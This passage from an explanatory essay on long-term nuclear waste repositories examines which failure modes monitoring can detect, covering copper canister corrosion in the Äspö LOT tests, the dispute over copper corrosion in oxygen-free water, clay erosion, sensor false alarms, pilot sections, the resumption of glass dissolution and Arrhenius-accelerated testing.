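The mechanical hypothesis worried the reviewers more. A gap of at most a few millimetres separates the copper shell from its iron insert. The swelling clay presses on the shell until the gap closes, so the copper has to creep (deform slowly) without cracking. Strain is greatest at the corners and near the weld. SKB adds phosphorus to make the copper more ductile and requires it to stretch by at least 15% before it breaks. Its tests show that the copper can take the expected deformation with a considerable margin.

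Critics questioned the theory of why phosphorus helps, and therefore whether the test results apply to a much slower load. The reviewers therefore assumed that slowly loaded copper might crack after stretching by only 1%, which is consistent with some tests on copper without phosphorus. If it did, the shell would probably crack near the weld. This was the only one of the critics' proposals that led to doses clearly above the regulatory target, because cracking could affect a much larger share of the canisters than corrosion could.

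The claim that the copper canister will stretch safely under load is among the hardest to check by monitoring. In a hole with plenty of groundwater, the clay becomes wet within decades. The load arrives while the canister is still hot, at a rate fairly close to that in SKB's longer tests, so the copper should stretch safely whether or not the critics are right. In a dry hole, the load may build up over centuries or millennia, after the canister has cooled. The two hypotheses predict different results under those conditions, but no one will be monitoring by then.

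So the canisters that produce the earliest results, those in wet holes, are the wrong sample for testing whether canisters in dry holes crack slowly. Even if operators instrumented a thousand wet holes and every canister deformed exactly as SKB predicted, the likelihood ratio for slow cracking in dry holes would still be close to 1.

Forsmark has unusually few fractures at repository depth, so dry holes may be common there. This is normally an advantage, because little water means little transport of sulphide or radioactive material. Conditions at Olkiluoto vary too. Smith, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Safety assessment for a KBS-3H spent nuclear fuel repository at Olkiluoto*, studied a variant of the design with canisters lying end to end in horizontal tunnels. They expected saturation times to differ widely between stretches of tunnel, but expected the clay in even the driest stretches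 to become fully wet eventually and then work as intended.

Engineers could in principle make the dry holes more informative by adding water. The load would then probably arrive while people were still watching, and the copper would be warmer. One variant of the horizontal design includes artificial watering, but it was meant for awkward sections of tunnel, not for monitoring. Wetting the holes would also replace the slow loading that critics worry about with the faster loading that SKB has tested. The effect of slow loading would remain unknown, but avoiding it may be better for a repository than finding out.

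### Failures that have not begun

Erosion of the clay has no early sign. The reviewers expect the groundwater at Forsmark to lose the salt that holds the clay together only after an ice sheet has formed and begun to melt. Until then, the buffer will be intact in every year of monitoring whether or not the clay would survive meltwater, so observing an intact buffer has a likelihood ratio of 1.

No instrument could detect erosion that has not started, whereas a sensitive enough one could in theory detect the first few atoms affected by a slow process such as corrosion. A trend line doesn't help either, because erosion begins only once the salt has gone, and until then even a century of flat readings would look like stability.

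Earthquakes occur at random times, but the result is much the same. Even if a damaging earthquake struck once every 10,000 years on average, a century would pass without one 99% of the time. A quiet century would then favour the hypothesis that the site has no such earthquakes by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01.

For both failure modes, the useful early measurement is of the rock rather than the process. According to Strömberg and colleagues, the main concern is the small fraction of holes that cross the fractures carrying the most water or fractures large enough to slip by a dangerous amount. Geologists can look for such fractures while the tunnels are open, and the operator can leave the affected holes empty. Vulnerable and safe holes look different on a fracture map today, so the map can be diagnostic of where damage would occur, but not of when the ice will come.

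Manufacturing faults are also worth checking for early. The critics suggested that hydrogen could react with oxide particles trapped in a weld and weaken the copper. Researchers found such particles in test welds in 2008, and engineers have since developed a way to prevent them by welding under protective gas. A short inspection of a weld at the factory can reveal more about this failure mode than a century of monitoring underground.

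### How programmes choose what to measure

Two European research projects developed methods for making these choices. MoDeRn, which ran from 2009 to 2013, recommended that programmes work from the top down. According to the project's *Monitoring During the Staged Implementation of Geological Disposal* (2014), a programme should begin with its main objectives, such as supporting evaluations of the repository's performance or protecting the environment. It can then use the safety case to identify processes that could affect the barriers' safety functions, find measurable parameters for those processes, and only then select instruments. A programme that starts with the instruments may choose what to measure based on technical preference.

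Its successor, Modern2020, turned this into a screening method with three levels. At the process level, a programme asks whether a process matters for safety after closure and how it should develop during the monitoring period. At the parameter level, it asks which parameters represent the process, and at the technology level, whether a technology can measure them without harming safety. Several national programmes tried the method on their own designs, and the project revised it in response. *Development and Demonstration of monitoring strategies and technologies for geological disposal*, the project summary on the EU's research portal, CORDIS, leaves the choice of what to monitor at each site to the national programmes.

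Nagra, the Swiss waste organisation, contributed a five-step version. *Pilot Repository Monitoring* (Blechschmidt, Lanyon and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a repository for high-level waste in a rock called Opalinus Clay. The steps are to check whether a parameter matters to safety, whether it should change noticeably during monitoring, whether anyone can measure it, whether there is a model and a safety limit to compare it with, and whether the overall reasons for monitoring it are good enough.

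Nagra gave high priority to 25 parameters because they could change significantly during the monitoring period, including the temperature, moisture and pressure of the buffer. Instruments could monitor 18 of them, and Nagra would infer the other seven from related measurements. It gave the canister's corrosion rate only secondary priority and would measure it once or occasionally. Nagra excluded the two quantities on the list closest to the long-horizon claim, the thickness of uncorroded metal and how long the canister will contain its waste, because neither should change appreciably during monitoring.

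That is a sensible use of limited instruments, but it mainly favors parameters that change. Only two of the 25 high-priority parameters, the temperature and the fluid pressure of the rock, have a numerical safety limit or are due to get one. Nagra intends to show through modelling and other arguments, not monitoring, that the repository will stay within those limits. If the measured temperatures agree well with the model, that would be strong evidence about later centuries too, because the fuel's heat output declines in a known way. The fluid pressure, however, may not peak until after monitoring ends.

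The screening also excludes quantities that the programme itself expects not to change. A critic who believes in rapid pitting would expect one of those quantities to change. Many public participants in MoDeRn's workshops wanted monitoring to check the repository's behaviour rather than to confirm it. The likelihood ratio gives a reason to do so, since a measurement is most informative when rival hypotheses predict different results. The programme could act on this cheaply by adding one or two measurements chosen by its critics.

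The Finnish and Swedish case in the MoDeRn Project's *Case Studies* (2013) assumes that no canister will be breached within 100 years, even if some corrode much faster than expected, so it doesn't consider monitoring what happens after a breach. It also leaves out permafrost because it is millennia away, mineral changes in the clay because they are too slow, and several processes of radionuclide migration because they are better studied in a laboratory. An earlier list of changes that building Onkalo might cause gave three processes the top rating both for understanding the site and for the repository's performance, but marked them as unfeasible to monitor: damage to the rock around the tunnels, changes in the minerals coating fractures, and changes in the rock itself.

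### A seal that would show its fault

Some failure modes pass all four tests. MoDeRn's German case is a repository in rock salt, where a shaft seal must keep out water from above. The seal has three plugs, one of bentonite and two of different concretes. Modellers compared a sound seal with a badly built one, in which the bentonite let water through about three times as easily, one concrete plug 10,000 times as easily and the other 100 times as easily.

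With the sound seal, water pressure rose slightly at only two of the nine monitoring levels in the first century, and significant changes took at least 300 years. With the bad seal, pressure began to rise within ten years at almost every level. Sensors between the plugs could detect the difference without weakening the plugs. A flat reading after ten years would therefore be strong evidence that the seal is sound, provided the model is right and the sensors still work.

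If a repository's top plug works properly, hardly any pressure reaches the lower levels within a century, so a fault in a lower plug would stay hidden for as long as the plug above it held. Multiple barriers make a repository safer, but the outer barrier can also keep the inner ones from being tested in the early years.

The project then examined 13 ways in which the salt repository might depart from its expected development. If no brine was present, the proposed sensors could detect six of them, including a poor shaft seal and unexpected stresses in the rock. Detection was uncertain for three others, and one, the carving of channels by glaciers, did not apply to the monitoring period. The sensors could not detect the remaining three, including the early failure of a waste container, which would be detectable only if brine got in.

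### Instruments behind the clay

Instruments have to survive heat, moisture, radiation and pressure for decades, and nobody can recalibrate or replace them. Their readings can drift, which is especially a problem when the safety argument depends on small changes over long periods. Cables can become leakage paths, so much of the research has focused on wireless sensors. Wet bentonite absorbs radio waves strongly, so the transmitters have to use very low frequencies and need relays to send signals further than about 25 metres.

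Battery life also limits how long monitoring can last. The transmitters in MoDeRn's Finnish and Swedish example would last about ten years if they took one measurement a day and sent data once a week. That would be long enough to catch the badly built shaft seal, but too short to follow the clay in even a moderately dry hole until it was wet. The project also developed a device with an expected life of 20 to 25 years, but it could transmit over only a few metres. A separate low-frequency system sent data through 225 metres of clay and rock in Belgium.

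Engineers can install many more instruments in a test tunnel without waste than in a real repository, where dense instrumentation would interfere with the barriers. In a full-scale heated test tunnel at Mont Terri in Switzerland, several hundred individual sensors and about 2.5 kilometres of optical fibre produced more than a million measurements a day, according to Blechschmidt and colleagues. A real repository would yield what they call "sparse" data, so its sensors should cover the dry parts of the rock as well as the wet parts that respond first.

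The MoDeRn partners suggest two ways to avoid the conflict between measuring and protecting. One is a dummy canister with the same size, weight, materials and heat output as a real one, which can carry instruments without endangering any waste. The other is a sacrificial cell, which holds real waste during monitoring. The operator empties and decommissions the cell before closing the repository.

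### What a pilot section adds

Swiss law goes further and requires a pilot repository, which is a small, separate section with a representative quantity of real waste. Its rock and construction must match the main repository's closely enough for the findings to apply there. The operator must fill and seal it before placing any waste in the main section. Under Nagra's 2021 timetable, that would happen in about 2060, and observation would continue until 2124. Boreholes from a nearby tunnel would allow some monitoring from outside the barriers.

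The main benefit of the pilot section is its head start. If the clay there behaves badly, Nagra can change the design before burying thousands of tonnes of waste the same way. The pilot can also carry more instruments. The regulator accepts that the instruments might damage the barriers, and requires a design that lets the operator move the pilot's waste to a new tunnel afterwards.

How much a small section can reveal depends on how the fault is distributed. If a design error affects every canister, even one instrumented canister may expose it. If a fault affects 1% of holes at random, a pilot with 30 canisters has only a 26% chance of including one, and it would need about 300 for a 95% chance. SKB calculates that erosion would affect about 1% of the holes at Forsmark, so a pilot there might well contain no vulnerable hole. Even if it did contain one, the erosion would not have started yet.

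A pilot section therefore improves the detection of common faults that appear quickly, but it is no better than any other monitoring at detecting latent ones. The Swiss regulator notes that many of the processes expected in the main repository are far too slow to record. It also warns that a very long observation period could reduce safety without adding much information, because tunnels would stay open and institutions might lose control of the site.

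### When a reading is out of range

Sensors also fail, and with many of them, some will give alarming readings even in a sound repository. If 200 sensors each have an independent 1% chance per year of drifting out of their expected range, there is an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in any given year.

An alarm is then weaker evidence than it seems. The assessor described earlier gave a 5% chance to faults that show in the window. If monitoring always catches those faults but also raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there are none, an alarm raises the chance of such a fault to 34%, and the repository is still more likely than not to be sound. If a second sensor with independent errors also raises the alarm, the chance rises to 84%. Two sensors of the same make in the same hot, wet clay may not have independent errors, which is one argument for using different types.

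For this reason the MoDeRn partners want programmes to set trigger values in advance. A trigger value is a reading that leads to further action, and it should be strict enough to give a warning well before the repository is in trouble. Exceeding it need not mean that anything is wrong. Like the IAEA, the partners also want programmes to decide beforehand how they will respond. This matters because an operator under pressure to keep to a schedule has a strong incentive to find an innocent explanation for the reading.

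Under Nagra's provisional plan, staff first check the equipment. If a sensor is faulty and they can fix it, monitoring continues. If they suspect a fault but can't confirm it, they may stop monitoring that parameter, on the principle that the safety case should never depend on a single parameter. If the equipment seems to work, they look for errors in the model, collect more data and make new predictions. If the new predictions threaten the safety case, the options range from modifying or replacing the barriers to retrieving the waste.

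Checking the sensor first is reasonable, given how often sensors will be at fault. But the plan treats good and bad surprises differently. If the repository is performing better than expected and the deviation remains unexplained, Nagra may simply continue monitoring. Yet an unexplained reading in either direction is evidence that the model has missed something, and whatever it has missed may not stay favourable for 100,000 years. A broken sensor can also produce the expected reading. The plan would be more convincing if it required an explanation for good surprises too, and if staff tested sensors with expected readings as carefully as those with unexpected ones.

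## Extrapolating measured rates

Researchers can dig up a piece of copper after twenty years in wet clay, clean it and weigh it to find how much metal it has lost. To forecast the loss over 100,000 years, they need a rate law, a formula for how damage grows with time. The measurement covers the first 0.02% of that period, and the forecast for the rest depends on the rate law.

### One micrometre, four forecasts

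Suppose the copper loses one micrometre in 20 years. 100,000 years is 5,000 times as long, so if the loss is proportional to time, it will reach 5 millimetres. If the loss grows with the square root of time, it will be √5,000, or about 71, micrometres. If whatever attacked the copper has been used up, the loss will stay at one micrometre.

Each law describes a different physical situation. The loss is linear when the attacking substance arrives at a steady rate and nothing builds up to stop it. It follows a square root when corrosion leaves a dense layer on the metal, so that the attacking substance has to diffuse through a barrier that keeps getting thicker. The rate is then inversely proportional to the thickness x:

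dx/dt = k/x, which gives x = √(2kt)

Damage can also speed up, for instance if it gradually destroys something protecting the metal. Every row of the table starts from the same one micrometre, and the example of acceleration is damage that grows with the square of time.

| Law | Loss after 100,000 years | Loss after 1 million years | 50 mm of copper gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply runs out | 1 micrometre | 1 micrometre | never |
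| Square root of time | 71 micrometres | 0.2 mm | 50 billion years |
| Linear | 5 mm | 50 mm | 1 million years |
| Square of time | all of it | all of it | 4,500 years |

Measuring the first micrometre more precisely hardly helps. A 10% error in that measurement changes the linear forecast from 5 millimetres to 5.5, while assuming that the loss grows with the square root of time instead of linearly changes the forecast by a factor of 71. If the loss grows as tⁿ, an error of 0.1 in the exponent n changes the 100,000-year forecast by a factor of 2.3.

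Researchers can estimate n by retrieving samples of different ages. But with one sample from year 6 and one from year 20, each measured to within 10%, the forecast is still uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction. That range assumes the same law holds for the remaining 99,980 years.

SKB's long-term law for its copper canisters is that corrosion proceeds at a very low, constant rate, rather than growing with the square root of time. The copper sulphide that forms in oxygen-free groundwater is porous and gives little protection. The clay around the canisters keeps corrosion slow, and because its thickness stays the same, sulphide eventually diffuses through it at a steady rate. The dispute is about whether experiments have shown a faster rate of corrosion.

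### Twenty years at Äspö

In the late 1990s SKB lowered seven test packages into boreholes about 450 metres down in its Äspö laboratory in southern Sweden. The experiment, called the Long Term Test of Buffer Material (LOT), mainly studied bentonite clay. Each package had a 4.7-metre copper tube with an electric heater inside and rings of the clay stacked around it. Staff weighed four small copper plates, called coupons, and embedded them in the clay. The S packages reached 90 °C, roughly what SKB expects in a repository, and the A packages reached 120 °C or more.

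SKB retrieved packages S2 and A3 in the autumn of 2019. In *Corrosion of copper after 20 years exposure in the bentonite field tests* (2020), Johansson, Svensson and colleagues weighed most of the coupons after removing the corrosion products with acid. The tubes were too big for this, so they estimated the loss from the amount of copper that had moved into the clay. When they tried the same method on the coupons, the results agreed fairly well with the weighing.

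The last two columns below show what the measurements would imply if the average rate over the 20 years continued.

| Copper surface | Loss in 20 years | Linear loss in 100,000 years | 50 mm gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold parts of the tubes, 20–40 °C | 0.2–0.6 micrometres | 1–3 mm | 1.7–5 million years |
| Coupons in both packages | 0.7–1.3 micrometres | 3.5–6.5 mm | 770,000–1.4 million years |
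| Hot part of tube S2, 70–90 °C | 3.9–4.8 micrometres | 20–24 mm | 210,000–260,000 years |
| Hot part of tube A3, 100–120 °C | 8.9–13.8 micrometres | 45–69 mm | 72,000–110,000 years |

The lower rows assume that the copper was still corroding in year 20 at its average rate since year 0. If that were true, they would cast serious doubt on whether the canister could last the intended million years.

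### The air that went in with the clay

When SKB installed a package, air filled pores in the clay, the sand above and below, and the gaps on either side of the clay rings. Johansson and colleagues estimate the total at about 70 litres, containing 0.65 moles of oxygen. Each oxygen molecule can turn four copper atoms into cuprous oxide, so this much oxygen could remove 13 micrometres of copper from the whole surface of the tube.

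The actual loss, averaged over hot and cold parts, was about 1.5 micrometres in S2 and 5.1 in A3. If groundwater had immediately filled the outer gap and the sand, the remaining oxygen would have accounted for about 4.3 micrometres, slightly less than the loss in A3. Johansson and colleagues consider this close enough, because the measurements are uncertain and the pipes for adding water were open to the tunnel for the first four months. They think the oxygen was probably gone within a year, but nobody measured it.

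A single early loss like this can dominate the average rate for decades. Suppose oxygen removes one micrometre of copper in the first year and sulphide then removes five nanometres a year, about the rate in wet, intact clay. After 20 years the total loss is 1.1 micrometres, an average of 55 nanometres a year. Extrapolating that average gives a loss of 5.5 millimetres in 100,000 years, but the copper would lose only about 0.5 millimetres. The test would need to run for 200 years before sulphide had removed as much copper as oxygen did.

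A falling average rate doesn't prove this, since the square-root law also produces one. The total losses in packages of different ages are more informative. Coupons from the packages that ran for one to two years lost 3.7 to 4.8 micrometres, those from the six-year package lost 1.5 to 2.5, and those from the 20-year packages lost the least. Copper doesn't grow back, so the packages must have started with different conditions, probably different amounts of available oxygen, and it makes no sense to fit a curve through them. Still, a steady process would have removed more than ten times as much copper in 20 years as in the shortest tests, so the coupons are strong evidence that most of the corrosion came early.

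The coupons are much weaker evidence about the slow rate that followed. Even if oxygen caused none of the loss, they corroded by at most 65 nanometres a year on average. That is a useful upper limit, but it is 13 times the expected sulphide rate, and at 65 nanometres a year the copper would be gone in less than a million years. SKB's much lower figure has to come from the sulphide content of the groundwater and the rate of diffusion through clay.

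The evidence from the hot tubes is less clear. The greatest loss was 9.6 micrometres in the six-year package, A2, and 13.8 in A3. If continuing corrosion caused the extra 4.2 micrometres, the rate was about 0.3 micrometres a year, or 30 millimetres in 100,000 years. SKB points out that the clay around the hottest part of A3 took four to six years to reach its full pressure, compared with less than two in A2, so the gap next to the tube may have stayed open to oxygen for longer. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results. The 30 millimetres is also an unrealistic forecast for a canister, which would never be as hot as that tube and would cool over the centuries.

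### Pits without a starting point

A canister fails where the corrosion is deepest, so the average loss alone doesn't determine when it fails. The deepest hollow Johansson and colleagues found on a cleaned coupon was 57 micrometres. That coupon had lost 1.2 micrometres on average, which would make the pitting factor nearly 50, twice the top of the published range.

But nobody had mapped the surfaces before the coupons went underground. Two spare coupons kept in dry storage for the 20 years also had hollows. One had a hollow 28 micrometres deep, although it had lost only about 0.16 micrometres on average. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a pitting factor of about 180. Cutting and milling must have caused many of the hollows, and without a starting map no one can subtract them. The acid may also have deepened some hollows or uncovered others.

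One coupon did carry an accidental record, a dent less than a tenth of a millimetre across left by a hardness test before the experiment. After 20 years the dent still had its shape, apart from some damage at one corner. This is reassuring only about that one spot.

Other retrieved copper has similar problems. SKB dug up two full-size test canisters after seven years, and researchers measured hundreds of pits and defects, all less than 7 micrometres deep, but an unused canister had a similar surface. In a five-year test at about 80 °C, the deepest pit was 21 micrometres, but unexposed samples had slightly deeper ones. The most worrying result comes from FEBEX, a Swiss experiment that heated two copper coupons in clay to as much as 100 °C for nearly 18 years. One lost about 9 micrometres on average, and the other had a pit about 100 micrometres deep. Johansson and colleagues accept that corrosion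 may have caused the pit.

A hundred micrometres is still only 0.2% of the shell's thickness. SKB's assessment allows for pits of up to about a millimetre from trapped oxygen. That oxygen runs out, so extrapolating the pits' growth over 100,000 years would be a mistake. None of these tests shows how pits grow in sulphide, because too little sulphide reached the copper.

In a newer experiment, running at Mont Terri in Switzerland since 2012, Cook, Milodowski and colleagues have examined steel and copper coatings after different exposures of up to three years. Retrieving samples at intervals helps show how corrosion progresses over time, but three years is too short to learn much about slow corrosion by sulphide.

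### The critics' reading

Peter Szakálos and Christofer Leygraf, corrosion researchers at the KTH technical university in Stockholm, read the LOT results very differently, as did MKG, a nuclear waste group set up by environmental organisations. They argued that microbes and chemical reactions used up the trapped oxygen before it could corrode the copper much. In an earlier Äspö experiment, REX, microbes had removed the oxygen from water in rock fractures within days, and the air in a heated Swiss test tunnel had lost its oxygen within months. If the same happened in LOT, something else must have corroded the tubes, and the critics proposed that it was the water itself. Szakálos and Leygraf called the results evidence of "catastrophic" corrosion.

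The LOT measurements don't support the claim by Milkas, another environmental group, that canisters might start leaking after 100 years. Even at the hottest tube's 20-year average corrosion rate, 50 millimetres of copper would last 72,000 years, or nearly 3,000 years with a pitting factor of 25.

The critics had better arguments than this one. Cuprous oxide, the main corrosion product on the coupons, can form with oxygen or, on their hypothesis, from water alone, so its presence is weak evidence of which reaction took place. SKB had examined cross-sections of the tubes from a cooler section but had not cut through the hottest parts or the bottom plates. MKG also asked why A3 had corroded more than A2 if both had started with the same amount of oxygen.

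SKB replied that, according to its oxygen calculation, the trapped air was enough to cause roughly the amount of corrosion measured in LOT, so there was no reason to infer another process. The company also argued that such a complicated field test could not settle whether pure water corrodes copper.

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority commissioned an outside review from the consultancy Galson Sciences. The resulting *Quality Assurance Review of the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company's LOT Experiment* (2021) found SKB's quality controls appropriate but identified the same gaps: no surface records, no measurements of microbes and no monitoring of when the oxygen ran out. The reviewers accepted that a temperature-dependent process requiring no oxygen might instead have caused the corrosion, if the clay had become wet quickly and microbes had consumed the oxygen before the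 tubes had been hot for long. They thought this explanation fitted poorly with the results from packages of different ages, and found no evidence in the results that SKB's interpretation was wrong.

SKB had planned to retrieve S2 and A3 after five years, and some critics believed that it waited to suppress the debate. According to SSM's full 2021 review, SKB extended the test as licensing was delayed, and internal documents from 1999 already mentioned that it might run for 20 years. Whatever the motive, retrieving one package after five years and the other after 20 would have provided more information about the rate law.

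SSM's own staff reached much the same conclusion in *Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens granskning av SKB:s analys och rapportering av kopparkorrosionsresultat från försökspaketen A3* (Strömberg, Egan and colleagues, 2021). They judged that the amount of corrosion matched what SKB's safety assessment would predict. They objected that REX had studied open fractures, whereas compacted clay leaves microbes little room, water or food. The Swiss experiments contained steel, which consumes oxygen as it rusts. They agreed that samples from the hottest parts of the tubes might have added information. They also concluded that LOT could neither confirm nor completely exclude corrosion by oxygen-free water.

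MKG wanted SKB to build new packages with oxygen sensors. SSM thought field conditions were too messy for this and that laboratory experiments would isolate the reaction better. SSM is right about the reaction, but a sensor would help to answer the simpler question of how long the oxygen lasted, which matters for interpreting every LOT tube.

### Can water alone corrode copper?

In established chemistry, copper can react with pure water, but only by an absurdly small amount:

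2Cu + H₂O ⇌ Cu₂O + H₂

The reaction stops once the hydrogen reaches a certain pressure. According to standard thermodynamic tables, the reaction requires about 90 kilojoules per mole. At room temperature, that gives a hydrogen pressure of exp(−90,000/RT), or roughly 10⁻¹⁶ bar, which is so low that for practical purposes the copper doesn't react.

The Swedish chemist Gunnar Hultquist challenged this in 1986. In 2007 he, Szakálos and a colleague published new experiments in which copper in water without oxygen appeared to give off hydrogen, and Hultquist's group reported further experiments in 2015. The critics base their chemistry on a measured hydrogen pressure of about a millibar, about ten trillion times the textbook value. No known copper compound could account for that pressure, so they proposed a new one, a solid with the formula CuOH.

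Hydrogen is difficult to use as evidence for such a claim because copper can contain some before it touches the water. Johansson and colleagues found traces in a spare LOT tube that had never been underground. A convincing experiment has to show that the hydrogen comes from new corrosion and, ideally, that the matching amount of corrosion product is present.

SKB funded further laboratory tests, with results published in 2017 and 2018, and the Finnish and Canadian waste programmes also examined the claim. Strömberg and colleagues concluded that these studies gave no reason to change the accepted account of copper corrosion. They added that if solid CuOH mattered, corrosion scientists would have known about it long ago. This argument is weaker than the experimental evidence, because the critics argue that other scientists had missed it.

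MKG distrusts some of this research. It objected to a contract with Uppsala University that let SKB use, change and process the results as it wished. Finland and Canada also plan to use copper, so their programmes have a stake in the results too, but they would take an enormous risk by hiding a flaw that could ruin their own repositories.

For the canister it matters less who is right about the reaction than how fast it could go. Suppose the critics are right and the hydrogen does build up to a millibar. To keep corroding, the copper then has to get rid of hydrogen, which can leave only by diffusing through the wet clay. The corrosion rate is roughly

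rate = 2VDc/L

where V is the volume of a mole of copper, D is the diffusivity of hydrogen in the clay, c is its concentration in water at a millibar, and L is the thickness of the clay. With D at 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second and 35 centimetres of clay, the copper loses about 0.1 nanometres a year, or a tenth of a millimetre in a million years. D could be several times higher without changing the conclusion. This agrees with the outside reviewers' view that sulphide would do far more damage than oxygen-free water in saturated clay.

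Even at the 100 nanometres a year that SSM assumed in its what-if analysis, the 50-millimetre shell would last 100,000 years, though not a million. The canister's safety over a million years therefore depends on rejecting the harshest version of the claim, or on the clay limiting the corrosion.

### Five questions from the court

The dispute reached the Swedish government through the licensing process. In January 2018 SSM recommended approval of the repository, but the Land and Environment Court at Nacka, which was reviewing the application under environmental law, wanted more information about five possible threats to the copper:

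1. corrosion by reaction with oxygen-free water;
2. pitting caused by sulphide;
3. stress corrosion cracking caused by sulphide, in which chemical attack and mechanical load together open a crack;
4. hydrogen embrittlement, in which hydrogen enters the metal and makes it easier to break;
5. the effect of radiation on pitting, stress corrosion cracking and embrittlement.

For the two sulphide questions, the court also asked about the "sauna effect". In a dry deposition hole, water may evaporate near the hot canister and leave its salt behind, exposing the copper to conditions much more corrosive than ordinary groundwater.

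SKB sent the government a supplement, and in September 2019 SSM concluded that the company had answered the questions satisfactorily and that the processes had little effect on the repository's overall protection. For oxygen-free water, SSM mainly argued that the driving force for the reaction would be extremely small under repository conditions. Substantial corrosion would need very salty or acidic water and a rapid flow of material to and from the copper.

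LOT could contribute very little to these answers. It had no source of gamma radiation and hardly any sulphide, and its hot, wet packages poorly represented conditions in a dry hole. Researchers measured some hydrogen on the tubes, but it was in the outermost layer and the deposits on it. After they ground and filed the surface, the tubes showed no clear difference from the spare tube. To study sulphide, researchers have to add it in controlled amounts in the laboratory, where corrosion is much faster than it would be behind the clay.

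This is typical of a slow process. The more realistic the field test, the less of the important reaction it contains.

### The glass that starts dissolving again

Copper corrosion slows when the oxygen is gone, and engineers know which process comes next. Corrosion of nuclear waste glass also slows, but it can then speed up again without any new substance arriving from outside.

France and several other countries reprocess spent fuel and melt the remaining high-level waste into borosilicate glass. In stage I, when water first reaches the glass, it breaks up the silicate network quickly, at what is called the initial rate. As silica builds up in the water, a gel forms on the surface and slows further corrosion. In stage II, the glass dissolves at a low residual rate, often thousands of times slower than the initial rate. If that rate continued, a block of glass could last for hundreds of thousands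 or even millions of years.

Under some conditions, a stage III follows, called the resumption of alteration. Zeolites, a family of aluminium silicate minerals, start to crystallise and take aluminium and silicon out of the water. This weakens the gel's protection, and the glass begins to dissolve quickly again.

Fournier, Frugier and Gin (2017), in *Contribution of zeolite-seeded experiments to the understanding of resumption of glass alteration*, kept powder made from a simplified waste glass in alkaline solutions at 90 °C, adding sodium hydroxide to hold the pH steady. At pH 10.4 the glass dissolved slowly until about day 100, when the rate rose. If the experiment had stopped on day 90, the dissolution curve would have shown a flat plateau and no sign that it was about to end.

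Dissolution resumed earlier and proceeded faster in more alkaline water. The resumed rate was about sixty times higher at pH 11.3 than at pH 10.4. At around pH 9, the pH the glass itself produces in pure water, dissolution didn't resume during the test. At 30 °C it resumed only in the most alkaline solution, where it rose after about 400 days to four times the plateau rate.

The aluminium concentration in the water began to fall about 50 days before the resumption at pH 10.4 and about 150 days before the one at 30 °C, because the growing crystals were already using up aluminium. The dissolution rate gave no warning, so aluminium is a diagnostic indicator in the previous section's sense and the dissolution rate is not. But aluminium gives no warning until crystals start to form, and before then a glass that will undergo a resumption can look the same as one that won't. Nobody will be sampling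 the water beside the glass in a sealed repository, either.

Most of the wait is for the first stable crystals to form, and it could be extremely long in cooler or less alkaline water. Fournier and colleagues shortened it by adding zeolite crystals as seeds. At pH 10.1, corrosion of the seeded glass sped up after 120 days to 0.013 grams per square metre per day, or roughly 2 micrometres a year. At pH 9, the seeds made no significant difference, however many the researchers added.

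That is encouraging, because many repositories should have water closer to pH 9 than to pH 11. However, the seeds were all of one type. At pH 10.1 a different zeolite, chabazite, grew on top of them, so the researchers suspected that chabazite seeds might have worked faster. The seeds they used didn't trigger the resumption at pH 9, but other zeolites might. The range between pH 9 and 10 also needed more study.

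Suppose glass dissolves at 5 nanometres a year on its plateau. Extrapolating twenty years of perfect measurements would give a loss of half a millimetre over 100,000 years. If the rate jumped to 2 micrometres a year after the first 1,000 years, the loss would be about 20 centimetres. The two histories are identical for the first 1,000 years, so better measurements of the plateau would not show which one will occur.

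Researchers have made progress on predicting the resumption, but mostly on its speed. *Glass Composition and Solution Speciation Effects on Stage III Dissolution* (Trivelpiece, Rice and Pantano, 2017) still described the resumption as unpredictable and its trigger as unidentified. Parruzot, Crum and colleagues then ran seeded tests on two low-activity waste glasses for up to 1,500 days at 22 to 90 °C (*Effect of zeolite type, temperature, and pH on Stage III glass alteration*, 2022). The fast stage persisted down to 40 °C with seeds.

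They also found an activation energy of 60 to 68 kilojoules per mole, a measure of how strongly the reaction's rate depends on temperature. At that value, the fast stage is about 24 to 36 times slower at 40 °C than at 90 °C. If the glass in the example behaved the same way, it would lose 5 to 8 millimetres instead of 20 centimetres, which is still at least ten times the loss predicted from the plateau.

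The start of the resumption is harder to predict than its speed. Seeds remove the delay before crystals first appear, so a seeded test can show what happens once crystals are growing but not how long that delay would be. More recent modelling, such as Frugier's *Mechanistic insights on the alteration of nuclear waste glass* (2025), concentrates on the layer that forms on the glass. A better account of that layer should improve predictions of the residual rate, but predicting when the resumption will start also requires knowing when zeolites will nucleate in a particular repository's water.

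Designers may be able to avoid the question by keeping cement away from the glass or using a less alkaline kind, since the resumption is mainly a risk in alkaline water and cement is one source of that alkalinity. The safety case then has to show that the water will stay below the dangerous pH for as long as the glass has to last. Measuring how slowly the glass is dissolving today cannot establish this, because it depends on the chemistry of the rock and the tunnels.

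## Accelerated tests and ancient materials

When a process is too slow to observe within the monitoring window, researchers can speed it up, usually with heat or a stronger dose of whatever does the damage, or they can study materials that have been ageing in similar conditions for centuries.

### Thirty years that stand for ten thousand

Most chemical reactions run faster when they are hotter. The Arrhenius equation describes by how much:

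k = A·exp(−E/RT)

Here k is the reaction rate, T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant and A is a constant for the reaction. E is the activation energy, the barrier that molecules have to get over before they react. Dividing the rate at a high temperature T₂ by the rate at a low temperature T₁ removes A:

acceleration = exp[(E/R)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Suppose a reaction has an activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole, and researchers run it at 90 °C to learn what will happen at 25 °C. The Arrhenius equation predicts that the reaction runs about e^5.78, or 320, times faster at 90 °C, so a 30-year test corresponds to about 9,700 years at 25 °C. This estimate depends heavily on the activation energy.

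| Activation energy, kJ/mol | Acceleration from 25 to 90 °C | What 30 years stand for |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | 540 years |
| 60 | 76 | 2,300 years |
| 80 | 320 | 9,700 years |
| 100 | 1,400 | 41,000 years |

Even a good measurement of E leaves a wide range of equivalent times. Reported values of E for the fast stage of glass corrosion run from 60 to 68, so the 30 years could correspond to anywhere from 2,300 to 4,100 years.

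With an activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole, a 30-year test would have to run at about 125 °C to represent 100,000 years, and at about 167 °C to represent a million years. Water boils at those temperatures unless it is under pressure. The heat would also kill the microbes that produce sulphide, so a copper corrosion test would lose one source of the sulphide it was meant to study.

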